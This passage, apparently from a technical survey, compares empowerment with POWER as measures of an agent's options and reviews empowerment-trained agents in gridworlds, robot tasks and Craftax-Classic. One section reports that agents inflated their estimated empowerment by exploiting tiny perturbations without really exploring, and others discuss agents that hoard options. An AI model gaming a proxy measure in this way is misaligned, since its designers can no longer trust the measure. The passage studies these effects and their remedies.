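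The hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about any range of goals. It is a reasonable rule of thumb when most of the states or sensor readings that the designer counts are ones somebody might care about. A designer can conclude more from low empowerment than from high empowerment. An agent in a state that scores below 1.37 bits can't attain each of four separate goals nine times in ten, whichever four they are, while an agent in a state that scores 10 bits may or may not be able to.

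## Where empowerment and power-averaged value prefer different states

Empowerment and POWER never rank two situations in opposite ways when one situation offers everything the other does, but most real choices involve a trade-off, where the measures can disagree. Suppose two agents face the same choice, and one takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment while the other takes the action that leads to the highest POWER. If an action could lead to several states, each agent averages its measure over them, which is how Turner and colleagues compare actions by POWER.

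The two agents always agree when each action has only one possible outcome, all states have independent rewards from the same distribution, and only the next step matters. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER agent then moves to the state with the most possible next states. An empowerment agent that looks one step ahead does the same, because its measure is the logarithm of the number of possible next states. The agents can disagree when actions have random outcomes, when goals depend on some differences between states more than on others, or when the agents look further ahead.

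### A gamble on the number of rooms

Suppose a corridor has two doors. The first leads to the antechamber with four buttons. The second leads to either the antechamber with one button or the one with 32, depending on a coin toss. The first door gives 2 bits of empowerment and the second gives 0 or 5 bits, an average of 2.5, so the empowerment agent chooses the second. With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.80 behind the first door and averages 0.735 behind the second, so the POWER agent chooses the first.

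The empowerment agent gambles when the chance of getting 32 buttons is above 40 percent, and the POWER agent when it is above 64 percent. Adding buttons to the larger antechamber would never make the POWER agent accept the coin toss. With rewards between 0 and 1, no antechamber has a POWER above 1, so the coin toss can't average more than 0.75, which is less than the POWER of four certain buttons. Empowerment has no upper limit, so the empowerment agent would give up four certain buttons for a 1 percent chance of a larger antechamber if that antechamber had more than 2²⁰⁰ buttons.

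The POWER agent's caution depends on the reward distribution:

| Rewards of the rooms | Four buttons for certain | Coin toss between 1 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.800 | 0.735 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.029 | 1.035 |
| Gumbel | 1.963 | 2.310 |
| One paying room in 64 | 0.063 | 0.258 |

With normally distributed rewards, the two doors are almost equally good. Normal rewards have no upper limit, so a larger set of rooms always has some chance of containing a much better one. When only one room in 64 has a reward, the risky door is worth about four times as much as the safe one.

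POWER matches empowerment exactly under the Gumbel distribution, which engineers use for extreme events such as floods. The largest of k Gumbel draws is on average ln k higher than a single draw, so POWER equals a constant plus 0.693 times the empowerment in bits, and the two agents make the same choice in every gamble between antechambers. An agent that seeks empowerment behaves here as if very good outcomes were rare but always possible, so that doubling its options always adds the same value. This is an assumption about goals, which are not part of the definition of empowerment.

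### Control that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme example of this disagreement. A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and has one of four goals, each to enter a particular room. The hall also has a board with seven switches. A robot can either unlock the doors and disconnect the switches, or lock the doors and connect the switches. The person then has three steps to act.

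With the switches connected, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step. Over three steps this gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors unlocked, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore connects the switches and makes every goal unattainable. If it unlocked the doors instead, the person could attain any of the four goals with certainty.

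The problem remains if we count only final states. In three steps, the person can set the board to 64 different arrangements, which gives 6 bits of empowerment, compared with 2.32 bits for the five places they could reach if the doors were open. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that the gap over trajectories can be arbitrarily large, because each extra switch increases the person's empowerment without helping with any goal.

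Whether the POWER agent avoids this mistake depends on where the rewards are. If only the four rooms have rewards, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a very patient person has a POWER of 0.80 with the doors unlocked and 0 with the switches connected. If instead every combination of the person's location and the board's arrangement has its own independent reward, the switches give the person more options. Seven switches have 128 arrangements, and a patient person can reach the best one and stop there. POWER is then 0.99 with the switches connected and 0.83 with the doors unlocked, so the POWER agent also chooses the switches.

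POWER therefore doesn't automatically protect against useless control. The designer can use the reward distribution to specify that the switches don't matter. With empowerment, the designer can do something similar by removing the switches from the sensor reading, which reduces the connected board's empowerment to 0 bits. Either way, the designer has to know which features of the world matter to the person.

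An interface can also give people control over the right things in a way they can't use. Suppose one button leads to the left room and another to the right room, and somebody swaps the wires overnight. Empowerment is 1 bit before and after the swap. POWER with uniform rewards stays at 2/3, because the best policy for each goal is still available. But a person who doesn't know about the swap always ends up in the worse room. The version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, which uses the policies the agent would actually follow, falls from 2/3 to 1/3, below the 1/2 that choosing at random would give.

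Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for goal revelation, the information a trajectory gives about a person's goal. In their example, a person pursues one of two goals and attains it nine times in ten, and the trajectory reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. After a swap, the trajectory still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well, but the person never attains it.

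### Outcomes that are too much alike

Even when goals do involve what the agent controls, its options may differ too little to matter. Ji and colleagues prove that when rewards change gradually across space, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment while all of the agent's options give almost the same reward.

For example, an agent might choose between two workbenches, each with a precise robot arm that places a cup once. The first arm can put the cup on any of 1,024 marks, all within half a centimetre of one point. The second can put it at either end of a four-metre bench. With γ = 0.9, potential empowerment is 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits at the first bench and 0.9 bits at the second.

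Suppose the reward for the cup's position lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 1 per metre. The best of the 1,024 marks is then worth at most 0.005 more than the midpoint. If the reward at the midpoint averages 0.5, POWER at the first bench is no higher than 0.505. The ends of the long bench are far enough apart for their rewards to be independent, and if both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, POWER at the second bench is 2/3. The POWER agent therefore chooses the long bench, while the empowerment agent chooses the 1,024 marks.

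Noise could change the empowerment agent's choice. If the first arm wobbled by several centimetres, its 1,024 marks would be practically one outcome. But a designer who added such noise on purpose would need to know how quickly the rewards change.

Ji and colleagues also examine rewards that depend on only a few features of the world. Suppose 32 rooms differ in colour but have the same temperature, and an agent's possible goals concern only temperature. In an antechamber with a button for each room and γ = 0.9, the agent has 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 bits of potential empowerment. All 32 rooms give the same reward under every goal, so the agent gains nothing by choosing among them. If that shared reward is uniform on [0, 1], POWER is 1/2. An antechamber with two buttons, one for a warm room and one for a cold room, has 0.9 bits of potential empowerment and a POWER of 2/3 if the rewards for warmth and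 cold are independent and uniform on [0, 1].

The general proof works the same way for any number of rooms. Ji and colleagues let the rewards vary only in a direction that none of the agent's skills can affect. The total amount of variation in the rewards can stay fixed while the agent's empowerment grows without limit and the benefit of choosing a skill remains zero. Their lower bound on average reward assumes that rewards vary equally in all directions, and it shrinks when they don't. If the variance in the least variable direction is a hundredth of the standard amount, the bound falls to a tenth of its original value.

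### Two reliable buttons or three unreliable ones

Another example from Ji and colleagues involves noise. In one environment, each of two skills always leads to its own target. In the other, each of three skills leads to its own target with probability 23/30 and to each of the other two with probability 7/60. Suppose the targets are rooms and the skills are buttons, and the agent chooses between the two reliable buttons and the three unreliable ones. If we leave out the time spent in the starting state, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit with the reliable buttons and 0.57 bits with the unreliable ones, even though the unreliable ones can reach more rooms.

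The three unreliable buttons score higher on Ji and colleagues' measure of average reward, at 0.95 against 0.80, but this depends on how they scale the rewards. They set the variance of each room's reward equal to the number of rooms, so the standard deviation is 1.73 with three rooms and 1.41 with two. That scaling suits their theorem but is less suitable for an agent choosing between two doors in one building, where a room's reward shouldn't be scaled up just because two other rooms lie behind the same door.

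If all the rooms have uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the three unreliable buttons have a POWER of 0.663, slightly below the 0.667 of the two reliable ones. Both agents then choose the reliable buttons. The disagreement returns if the unreliable buttons are a little better:

| Buttons | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two, always correct | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Three, correct 76.7 percent of the time | 0.57 | 0.663 |
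| Three, correct 80 percent of the time | 0.66 | 0.675 |
| Three, always correct | 1.58 | 0.750 |

The agents disagree when the three buttons are correct between about 78 and just under 90 percent of the time. Below that range both choose two buttons, and above it both choose three. If the three buttons are correct 80 percent of the time instead of always, POWER falls by a tenth and empowerment by more than half, because weaker control reduces information by a larger fraction than it reduces reward.

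The empowerment agent gambled on the number of rooms but avoids unreliable buttons because chance acts at different times in the two cases. The coin toss comes before the agent chooses, so if it gets 32 buttons, it can still use all of them. The noise in the buttons comes after the choice and partly undoes it.

### Horizons and paths

Turner and colleagues raise two further objections that concern time. The original form of empowerment considers the agent's state after exactly n steps, and its value can depend heavily on n. Suppose a hall has four side rooms, and at every step the agent must move from the hall to a room or from a room back to the hall. After one step, an agent that starts in the hall can be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After two steps it must be back in the hall, so its empowerment is 0. For an agent that starts in a side room, the values are reversed.

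The empowerment agent prefers the hall when the horizon n is odd and a side room when n is even. The empowerment values keep alternating as n grows instead of converging. Turner and colleagues point out this defect in a small environment of their own. POWER doesn't alternate because it adds up discounted rewards from all future steps. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.658 in the hall and 0.642 in a side room. Both values approach 0.65 as γ approaches 1.

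A short horizon can also make a temporary loss of control look serious. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recordings of simulated robots. The estimate rises as a gripper approaches and grasps a block, falls while the arm carries the block, and rises again as the arm lowers and releases it. The gripper must stay closed to keep control of the block in the air, so the arm has fewer ways to affect what happens next. In a maze, estimated empowerment collapses at the entrance to a one-way teleporter because the agent can't control where it comes out.

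A patient POWER agent may give very little weight to a single step it can't control. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent at random to one of four rooms with uniform rewards, and the agent can then stay there or go to any other room in one step. One-step empowerment is 0 bits at the teleporter and 1 bit in an antechamber with two buttons. With γ = 0.99, however, POWER is 0.797 at the teleporter and 0.667 in the antechamber, because the agent spends just one step in a room it didn't choose. An empowerment agent that looks two steps ahead also prefers the teleporter, where two-step empowerment is 2 bits.

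The other objection is that empowerment based on a single future state can miss control over the path. In a simplified version of the example, an agent passes through a red or a blue corridor on its way to a left or right room. In one building, the red corridor leads only to the left room and the blue corridor only to the right room. In another, each corridor leads to both rooms. Empowerment at the entrance is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon, because the agent can reach either corridor in one step and either room after that. But only the second building always lets the agent combine the better corridor with the better room. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.651 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. For a less patient agent with γ = 0.5, the values are 0.617 and 0.667.

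Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a different version of empowerment might handle these cases, perhaps one that measures the capacity from actions to whole trajectories. That version does handle both examples. The first building has two trajectories and the second has four, so empowerment is 1 bit in the first and 2 bits in the second. In the hall with four side rooms, trajectory empowerment grows with the horizon and is never lower in the hall than in a side room. Turner and colleagues still consider POWER a more natural choice for Markov decision processes because its definition uses optimal value.

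The discounted version of empowerment that Ji and colleagues use fixes only one of the examples. Because the run stops at a random time, odd and even steps both count. With γ = 0.9, the hall has 0.95 bits and a side room has at most 0.85. But this version still depends only on the state where each run stops. It gives both buildings with corridors 0.9 bits, so an agent guided by it has no reason to prefer the one with more freedom.

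Using whole trajectories also gives the agent credit for differences along the way that nobody cares about. In the example with the switches, the locked hall leads by 3.7 bits when only final states count and by 5.3 bits when trajectories count. The objections about timing and paths therefore apply to particular versions of empowerment, and better versions can avoid them. But every version still counts useless control unless the designer restricts what counts as an outcome.

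### How often the measures disagree in random environments

These examples show that empowerment can go wrong, but their designers chose them for that purpose. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random states, which gives some idea of how much the measures differ in environments not designed to separate them. In each state, the person pursues a goal with the action most likely to bring it about.

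Empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the attainment floor, which stands in for POWER here, and 0.75 with goal revelation. The 0.75 correlation means that empowerment and goal revelation put about 88 percent of pairs of states in the same order. They were highest in the same state in 57.8 percent of environments. Goal revelation and the attainment floor had a rank correlation of 0.62 and were highest in the same state in 41.8 percent of environments.

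The two measures agree about the best state far more often than they would by chance, since two unrelated measures would pick the same one of an environment's 50 states only 2 percent of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this agreement as close to a coin flip, which makes it sound weaker than it is. The best state by one measure also tended to rank high on the other. On average, the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96.4th percentile for goal revelation.

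Random outcomes hid most of the information about the goal. Five equally likely goals involve 2.32 bits of uncertainty. On average, the trajectory revealed 0.50 bits and random outcomes hid 1.69. The remaining 0.14 bits were lost because different goals called for the same action in a third of the states. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation rose to 0.81 when each action led mostly to a few outcomes. It was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

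The simulation's design favoured agreement in several ways. Every outcome was a goal, so the person never had useless control like that offered by the board of switches. The person always knew which action was best for a goal, which excluded cases like the swapped wires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out both features and warn that changing either one can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulation also covered only one step, so the measures couldn't diverge because of timing or paths. All states had the same number of actions and outcomes, which ruled out contrasts as large as the one between an antechamber with one button and one with 32.

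The correlation of 0.58 under these conditions therefore probably overstates how well empowerment would track goal attainment in a world full of details that people don't care about. It also comes from one reward distribution, and POWER could rank the same states differently under a different one.

### Agents that keep their options open

Although they sometimes prefer different states, the empowerment agent and the POWER agent are both rewarded for having options, and using an option often means losing others. If either agent could wait in the antechamber with four buttons, it would never press one. With uniformly distributed rewards in the rooms and none in the antechamber, POWER is 0.80 while the agent waits and 0.50 once it enters a room.

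*Active Inference* (2026) borrows an example from Daniel Polani that shows how seeking empowerment differs from pursuing a goal. A footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where the ball goes next. In front of an open goal, however, a player who wants to score has only one option, so the player's actual empowerment is smaller. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment would have no reason to shoot unless scoring left it with more options than having the ball.

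An agent with an ordinary goal may still gather options before it uses them. Turner and colleagues compare this to a consumer earning money to spend it. In one of their environments, a policy takes the most POWER-seeking action in one state and the least POWER-seeking action in the next. They also prove that if γ is 1 and the agent can stay where it is, no action increases its POWER in expectation. An agent that doesn't discount future reward can already reach everything it could reach after moving, and the extra time makes no difference.

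Even the gathering stage can take an agent out of its way. The environment where going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to 2/3 can be pictured as an entrance with two doors. The north door opens into a hall with one room of its own and a passage to a lobby. The north-east door opens directly into the lobby, which has two rooms. An agent can reach all three rooms from the hall, but only two from the lobby. The POWER agent goes north if γ is close to 1. So does an empowerment agent that looks two steps ahead, since empowerment is 1.58 bits in the hall and 1 bit in the lobby.

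For a patient agent that already knows its goal, each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best. Going north is optimal only for the third of reward functions where the best room is the one off the hall. For the other two-thirds, going straight to the lobby is better. Such an agent would almost never use the passage, because if it wanted a room off the lobby, it would have taken the north-east door. The hall's POWER still includes the rooms off the lobby.

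Going north makes sense for a patient agent that has to pick a door before it learns its goal, because it can still get to any of the three rooms afterwards. If the agent knows that its goal is a room off the lobby, going through the hall only delays it by a step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards only in the rooms, that delay reduces the value it can get by 1 percent.

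## How agents trained on empowerment behave

The examples so far are small enough that empowerment can be calculated exactly by going through every action sequence. Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional game of gathering, crafting and fighting, has 17 actions, so there are about two trillion ten-step sequences from every position. A learning agent also doesn't know the game's transition probabilities, and it needs a score for every state it might move to. Researchers therefore train agents on estimates of empowerment, and the agents' behaviour depends on the estimator as well as on the definition of empowerment.

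### Guessing the action from the outcome

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaced the exact calculation of empowerment with a guessing task. After the agent acts, a neural network called the decoder receives the states before and after, and assigns a probability to each action sequence the agent might have used. If the decoder can recover the actions from these states, the actions must have affected the resulting state.

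A short derivation turns this success into a number of bits. Because mutual information is symmetric, it can start from the uncertainty about the actions:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The last term is the average of −log₂ p(a | s′, s), where p is the true probability of the action sequence given the two states. Nobody knows p, but the decoder's probability q can take its place. The average of log₂ p exceeds the average of log₂ q by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so

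I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s′, s)

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in 2003. Its first term depends only on how the agent picks its actions, which is already known. The agent can estimate the second term by acting and averaging the results, without calculating transition probabilities.

If the agent presses the antechamber's four buttons equally often, the first term is 2 bits. An untrained decoder that gives every button a probability of 1/4 yields a bound of 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A decoder that gives the correct button a probability of 0.7 yields 2 − 0.51 = 1.49 bits, and one that gives it 0.99 yields 1.99 bits. A decoder that gives the correct button only 0.1 yields −1.32 bits, which is a valid bound but uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

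Mohamed and Rezende find the capacity by alternating between two updates. They train the decoder on past experience, then shift the agent's test signal toward sequences the decoder can identify, making each sequence's probability proportional to the exponential of its average log q. With a perfect decoder and a temperature of 1, the second update is the same multiplication that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm performs in each round. The exponentials add up to the effective number of outcomes. For four buttons and a perfect decoder, each exponential is 1, so the sum is 4 and the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Another network learns the logarithm of this sum for each state, so the trained system can score a new state in one pass, even from an image.

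An empowerment estimate can be too low because the decoder is poor or because the agent's behaviour is far from what would best reveal its control. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* warns that many learned estimators measure only the current policy's control, which can be a very weak lower bound on potential empowerment.

### From action sequences to skills

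A year later, Gregor and colleagues had the decoder guess a skill's code instead of a list of actions. The agent starts in s₀, draws a code z, follows that skill to a final state and receives the reward

r = log₂ q(z | s₀, final state) − log₂ p(z)

With 30 equally likely skills, the reward is log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, if the final state identifies the skill with certainty, and 0 if it gives no clue. The agent can raise its reward only by making different skills end in different places. In a gridworld where the agent was pushed at random after one step in five, it learned 30 skills that headed for separate spots. The critic predicts the reward from the starting state, so its output is an estimate of empowerment.

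The method was hard to train because the reward changed whenever the decoder did. It worked with simple linear functions but failed with neural networks until Gregor and colleagues alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the decoder with the policy fixed. Unlike a coverage bonus, the method also discouraged exploration. A skill that reached a new place received little reward there, because the decoder had not been trained on that place and its prediction was wrong.

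A second version avoids part of this difficulty by having the decoder infer individual actions from the final observation, which lets it learn from any experience, including random moves. On a six-by-six grid with three blocks to push, the agent's effective number of outcomes reached about 1,200. It learned to move around first and to use the blocks later. In another test, the actions changed the values of two handwritten digits, but the particular image of each digit was random. The agent reached an effective 99.5 outcomes out of the 100 pairs of values, although billions of images were possible. Two objects drifting at random across a gridworld likewise didn't affect how much control the agent achieved. These results confirm that variety outside a trained agent's control doesn't count, as the subtraction in the formula implies.

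Later work on skill learning kept the idea of rewarding recognizable behaviour. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues applied it in 2019 to the states a skill visits along the way, and others applied it to single transitions. Many recent methods replace the decoder with a *contrastive* classifier. Instead of assigning probabilities to all possible codes, which is difficult when codes are continuous, the classifier gives a score f to any pairing of a code with an outcome. Training teaches it to pick the code that was really in use out of a batch of random ones. The information estimate is

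f(true code) − log of the average of exp f over the batch

With 1,024 codes in the batch, including the true one, the estimate can never exceed log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

Most of these methods maximize effective empowerment from one starting state and don't teach an agent to seek potential empowerment.

### Using skills to score a position

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, use skill learning to do both. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment, trains two policies. The *skill policy* tries to make its code recognizable from what it does. The *positioning policy* has no code and moves to states where the skills do well. Training repeats these steps:

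1. Start an episode and run the positioning policy for 100 steps. Call the state it reaches s₀.
2. Draw a random skill code and run the skill policy with that code for the rest of the episode, which is 300 more steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in Craftax-Classic.
3. Train a contrastive classifier to identify the code from an earlier state and one that the skill reached a random number of steps later.
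4. Train the skill policy and its critic, using the classifier's score as the reward.
5. Score a state by asking the skill critic how well a skill would do if it began there, and average the answer over eight random codes.
6. Train the positioning policy and its own critic, using that score as the reward at every step.

The skill critic thus provides the measurement. If it is accurate, the average in step 5 is at most the skills' effective empowerment in that state, which is at most the state's potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is perfect and the policy improves in each round, the information that skills convey from a given starting state never falls. They add that neural networks don't meet these conditions in practice.

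The mid-episode switch matters because the critic can score a state reliably only if skills have started near it. To test this, Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the usual starting state, giving the positioning policy a quarter of the episodes and the skills the rest. The skills were still sensible near the start, but the positioning policy ended far from the useful places in the robot tasks and achieved little in Craftax-Classic.

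### What the agents did

Ji and colleagues trained agents without a task reward in three simulated robot tasks and one game. They did five training runs for each, with different random seeds.

| Task | What counts as an outcome | Positioning policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: a four-legged robot in an arena with a ball | All 42 features of robot and ball | Walks to the centre and stays | Spread out across the arena |
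| AntSoccer: the same robot and arena | The ball's position | Goes to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench: a gripper and three blocks | The blocks' positions | Moves behind the blocks and stays | Knock the blocks in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | 12 items in the inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and craft more tools |

The robots behave much as the theory predicts. The centre of an arena is far from the walls, and a robot whose only outcome is the ball's position has no control until it can reach the ball. However, AntSoccer is an easy test of positioning because the ball starts in the centre and the robot starts 80 percent of the way there from its usual corner. The skills are stronger evidence, since they moved the ball into 539 of the arena's 576 square-metre cells during training.

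Two earlier methods did worse. Agents trained with Mohamed and Rezende's method barely moved in either ant task, and the method's estimates were unstable. Agents trained with LatentGCE, a 2020 method that learns a simplified linear model of the environment, also stood still in Ant. When they did reach the ball, they sometimes kicked it into a corner, where they could do little with it. No complete public version of either method existed, so Ji and colleagues had to write much of the comparison code themselves, and some of the gap may come from their adaptations.

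Craftax-Classic has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and an agent's score is the number it unlocks. The agents unlocked seven to eight per episode after a billion steps. Ji and colleagues give about 5.5 as the best earlier result for an intrinsic reward with the same amount of training. The gain is substantial, but the new method also runs 0.9 uncounted simulated steps for every counted one, because it trains its classifier by copying game states and running fresh skills from them. A robot in the real world could not copy its situation this way.

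The result also fits Keller and colleagues' suspicion that poor estimators made the rewards for control less effective in their own Craftax tests, although those tests didn't count achievements.

The evidence for the most striking behaviours is thinner. In one episode that Ji and colleagues trace in detail, the positioning policy collects wood, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden sword. Different skills then continue from the same point by making a pickaxe, planting a sapling, collecting stone, building a furnace or defeating an enemy. This episode comes from a single seed, as do the main examples of gathering resources and making tools, of building a "house" out of plants and crafting tables early in training, and of dodging or killing zombies and skeletons. For building, Ji and colleagues also show placed tiles from the other four seeds, but in selected episodes. The achievement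 counts show that agents regularly do several useful things in the game, but not how often an agent builds a shelter or whether it does so because enemies are near.

Some of the building may have a simpler explanation. The skills earn reward for changing the inventory, and placing a table uses up wood, while planting uses up a sapling. Survival is harder to explain this way because the inventory in this experiment leaves out health, hunger and thirst, so avoiding a zombie earns no reward in itself. However, an agent that dies can no longer change its inventory, so it must stay alive to keep control.

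Ji and colleagues compared these agents with agents rewarded 1 for every step they stayed alive. The survival agents learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. Rewarding survival therefore isn't enough to produce the tool use, at least in this game. Ji and colleagues describe the comparison without giving figures, so it doesn't show which kind of agent lives longer.

### How much the designers chose

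In all four tasks, the agents' behaviour follows from the outcomes listed in the table, which the designers chose. In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues restricted the outcomes to the inventory because an agent that seeks control over its health would benefit from a skill for losing health. This restriction focuses the agents on the part of the game where most progress happens, so it builds knowledge of the game into training even though the agents get no task reward.

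In a continuous world without noise, skills can score highly for differences too small to matter, just as fixed action sequences can. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* gives the score for K equally likely skills as exactly γ log₂ K bits whenever no two of their paths share a state after the start. With 1,024 skills and γ = 0.99, that is 9.9 bits, whether the paths end metres or a fraction of a millimetre apart.

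Some trained agents raised their estimated empowerment without exploring more. In the Ant task, Ji and colleagues tried a classifier that conditions on the exact starting state, as the definition of empowerment requires. It learned to recognize skills from tiny perturbations, so the information estimate rose while the positioning policy hardly moved. A more flexible classifier gave higher estimates in Ant than the standard version, although the robot explored less. In AntSoccer, the skills learned with the flexible classifier barely moved the ball, which visited 280 cells, compared with 539 for the standard version.

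The remedy is to make small differences hard to detect. Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states that the classifier receives in the robot tasks. They also restrict the classifier's form so that a skill scores well only if it moves the agent's learned representation of the world steadily in the direction its code specifies. The method for offline data adds noise to the actions, which blurs each skill's path so that only well-separated paths can be told apart. Noise is unnecessary in Craftax-Classic because an inventory changes only by whole items.

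Because a high estimate can be worthless, Ji and colleagues also judged the agents by outside measures, such as distance to the ball and achievements. In Craftax-Classic, agents could do well on these measures without a high or valid empowerment estimate. The classifier's reward contains a penalty, the log of the average in the contrastive formula. The penalty makes the reward a valid bound on information but discourages exploration. They therefore left it out for the first 600 million steps and phased it in over the next billion. One billion steps into training, the penalty had 40 percent of its full weight and the agents were already unlocking seven to eight achievements. Agents trained with the full penalty throughout learned far fewer achievements. Agents trained without it learned the most, more than nine, although their critics no longer estimated a bound on empowerment. Another variant,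 with a different classifier, had high achievement scores while its empowerment estimates collapsed.

Ji and colleagues count achievements over both phases of an episode, and the skills control the agent for up to 900 of the 1,000 steps. The achievement count is therefore weak evidence that seeking empowerment, rather than learning varied skills, produced the progress. The robots' positions are better evidence for the effect of seeking empowerment, because there the positioning policy acts alone and ends where the definition implies it should.

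The choice of outcomes also matters when several agents seek empowerment at once. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) computed empowerment during the simulation instead of training a network, and each agent treated the others' actions as noise in its own channel. Two pendulums joined by a tendon cooperated when they were about equally strong, but one dominated the other when their strengths differed. In a simulated flock of 125, agents that each sought their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work, agents that counted the distinct views they could reach formed a single aligned flock. The two objectives are closely related, and Shah and colleagues stress that the precise choice of sensor matters.

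### Empowerment as pre-training

Staying in the middle of an arena is useful only if it helps an agent with a later task. Gregor and colleagues ran a small test for this kind of benefit in 2016. Their agent first practised control in a gridworld with four rooms, then received a reward for reaching one particular cell. It learned to collect the reward significantly faster than an agent that had not practised.

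Schneider and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025. They calculated the empowerment of every cell in a gridworld exactly, trained agents with these values as the only reward, and then trained them further to reach a goal. For the simpler algorithms, they used every possible goal cell in turn, which made 835 runs per algorithm.

The experiment also compared two ways of using empowerment. One group of agents learned the best test signal, which spreads their visits evenly over the cells they can reach. The other group learned to seek cells with high empowerment. Both groups later learned their goals faster than untrained agents, and the second group learned fastest. Intermediate horizons helped more than very short or very long ones. The discounted sum over all horizons worked best, and the results hardly depended on its weight λ, which Schneider and colleagues fixed at 0.95.

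The benefit varied with the learning algorithm. REINFORCE, which learns a policy from complete returns, benefited clearly both with and without a baseline. An actor–critic agent benefited less. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more elaborate actor–critic method, showed no clear benefit and no harm. A deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action and has no separate policy, learned somewhat faster and reached a better final result.

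Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training helped the simpler agents more because it steadies the learning signal, which the more advanced algorithms already do by other means. But the difference could come from the task as much as from the algorithm. The simpler agents received their position as a code and learned one goal per run, while the PPO and deep Q-network agents saw images that showed a new random goal in each episode.

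A PPO agent that kept its pre-trained policy but started with an untrained critic did about as well as one that kept both. Pre-training had given PPO no clear advantage, however, so this is only weak evidence that a critic trained on empowerment is no use on a new task.

The goals in the main experiment also favoured empowerment because they covered every cell equally. Control over any state therefore served some goal, as the bound in *The Geometry of Empowerment* assumes. Placing every goal at the end of a long dead end would be a harder test, because pre-training teaches the agent to avoid dead ends.

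### Empowerment mixed with task reward

A designer who already has a task can add empowerment to its reward. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, use the combined reward

α R(s, a) + β log [ p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s) ]

R is the task reward, and the logarithm is high when the next state reveals which action the agent took. The weights α and β set the balance between the two. With β = 0, the optimal values are the ordinary ones from Bellman's equation. With α = 0, each state's value is a discounted sum of one-step empowerment along the agent's path. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the combined problem has a single set of optimal values for any mixture, and that a repeated update finds it. In their gridworld, the highest values move gradually from open areas to cells near the goal as α grows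 and β shrinks.

Leibfried and colleagues then tested two versions on simulated robots, with ten seeds per run. One version learns task and empowerment together through the combined reward. The other learns empowerment separately and adds it as a bonus to soft actor-critic, a strong standard method. Both learned faster at the start on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, the combined reward helped a four-legged robot early in training, while the bonus helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Neither version was consistently better than soft actor-critic alone. Leibfried and colleagues point out that a task may give its highest rewards in states with little empowerment, so the two parts of the reward can conflict.

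Massari and colleagues' gridworld results are similarly mixed. Their bonus compares two predictors of the next observation, one of which is given the agent's action, and rewards the agent when that information improves the prediction. In the chain of three rooms, agents with this bonus needed a tenth as many steps as agents with only the task reward, 0.67 million against 6.7 million. (That average counts runs that never succeeded as 10 million steps.) Where the agent had to fetch a key from behind one door to open another, the gain was small, 0.21 against 0.25 million. In a third task, where a key opened the only door to the goal, the averages were 2.7 and 2.8 million and the difference was not significant. Holding a key gives an agent more control, but most of the benefit comes later than the one step ahead that the bonus covers.

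Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, multiply the two signals instead of adding them. They train vehicles to reach a target without hitting anything, with the reward

task reward × log (c × volume of positions reachable without a collision)

The task reward lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the vehicle nears the target. The reachable volume replaces empowerment because, in a continuous system with a small, constant amount of noise, its logarithm differs from empowerment only by a constant. The program estimates this volume by simulating many possible control signals over roughly the time the vehicle needs to stop from full speed. A fast drone close to a wall can therefore have a low score even if a slow one in the same place is safe.

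Multiplying the control and task terms limits the conflict between them. A vehicle receives almost no reward in open space far from its target, where the task reward is close to zero, and none at the target if it can barely move. The reward is positive only if the reachable volume exceeds 1/c, so a smaller constant c makes the agent more cautious.

Daubt and Redder tested drones on 100 layouts with a randomly placed obstacle:

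| Agent | Reached the target | Time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| With reachable volume, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| With reachable volume, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
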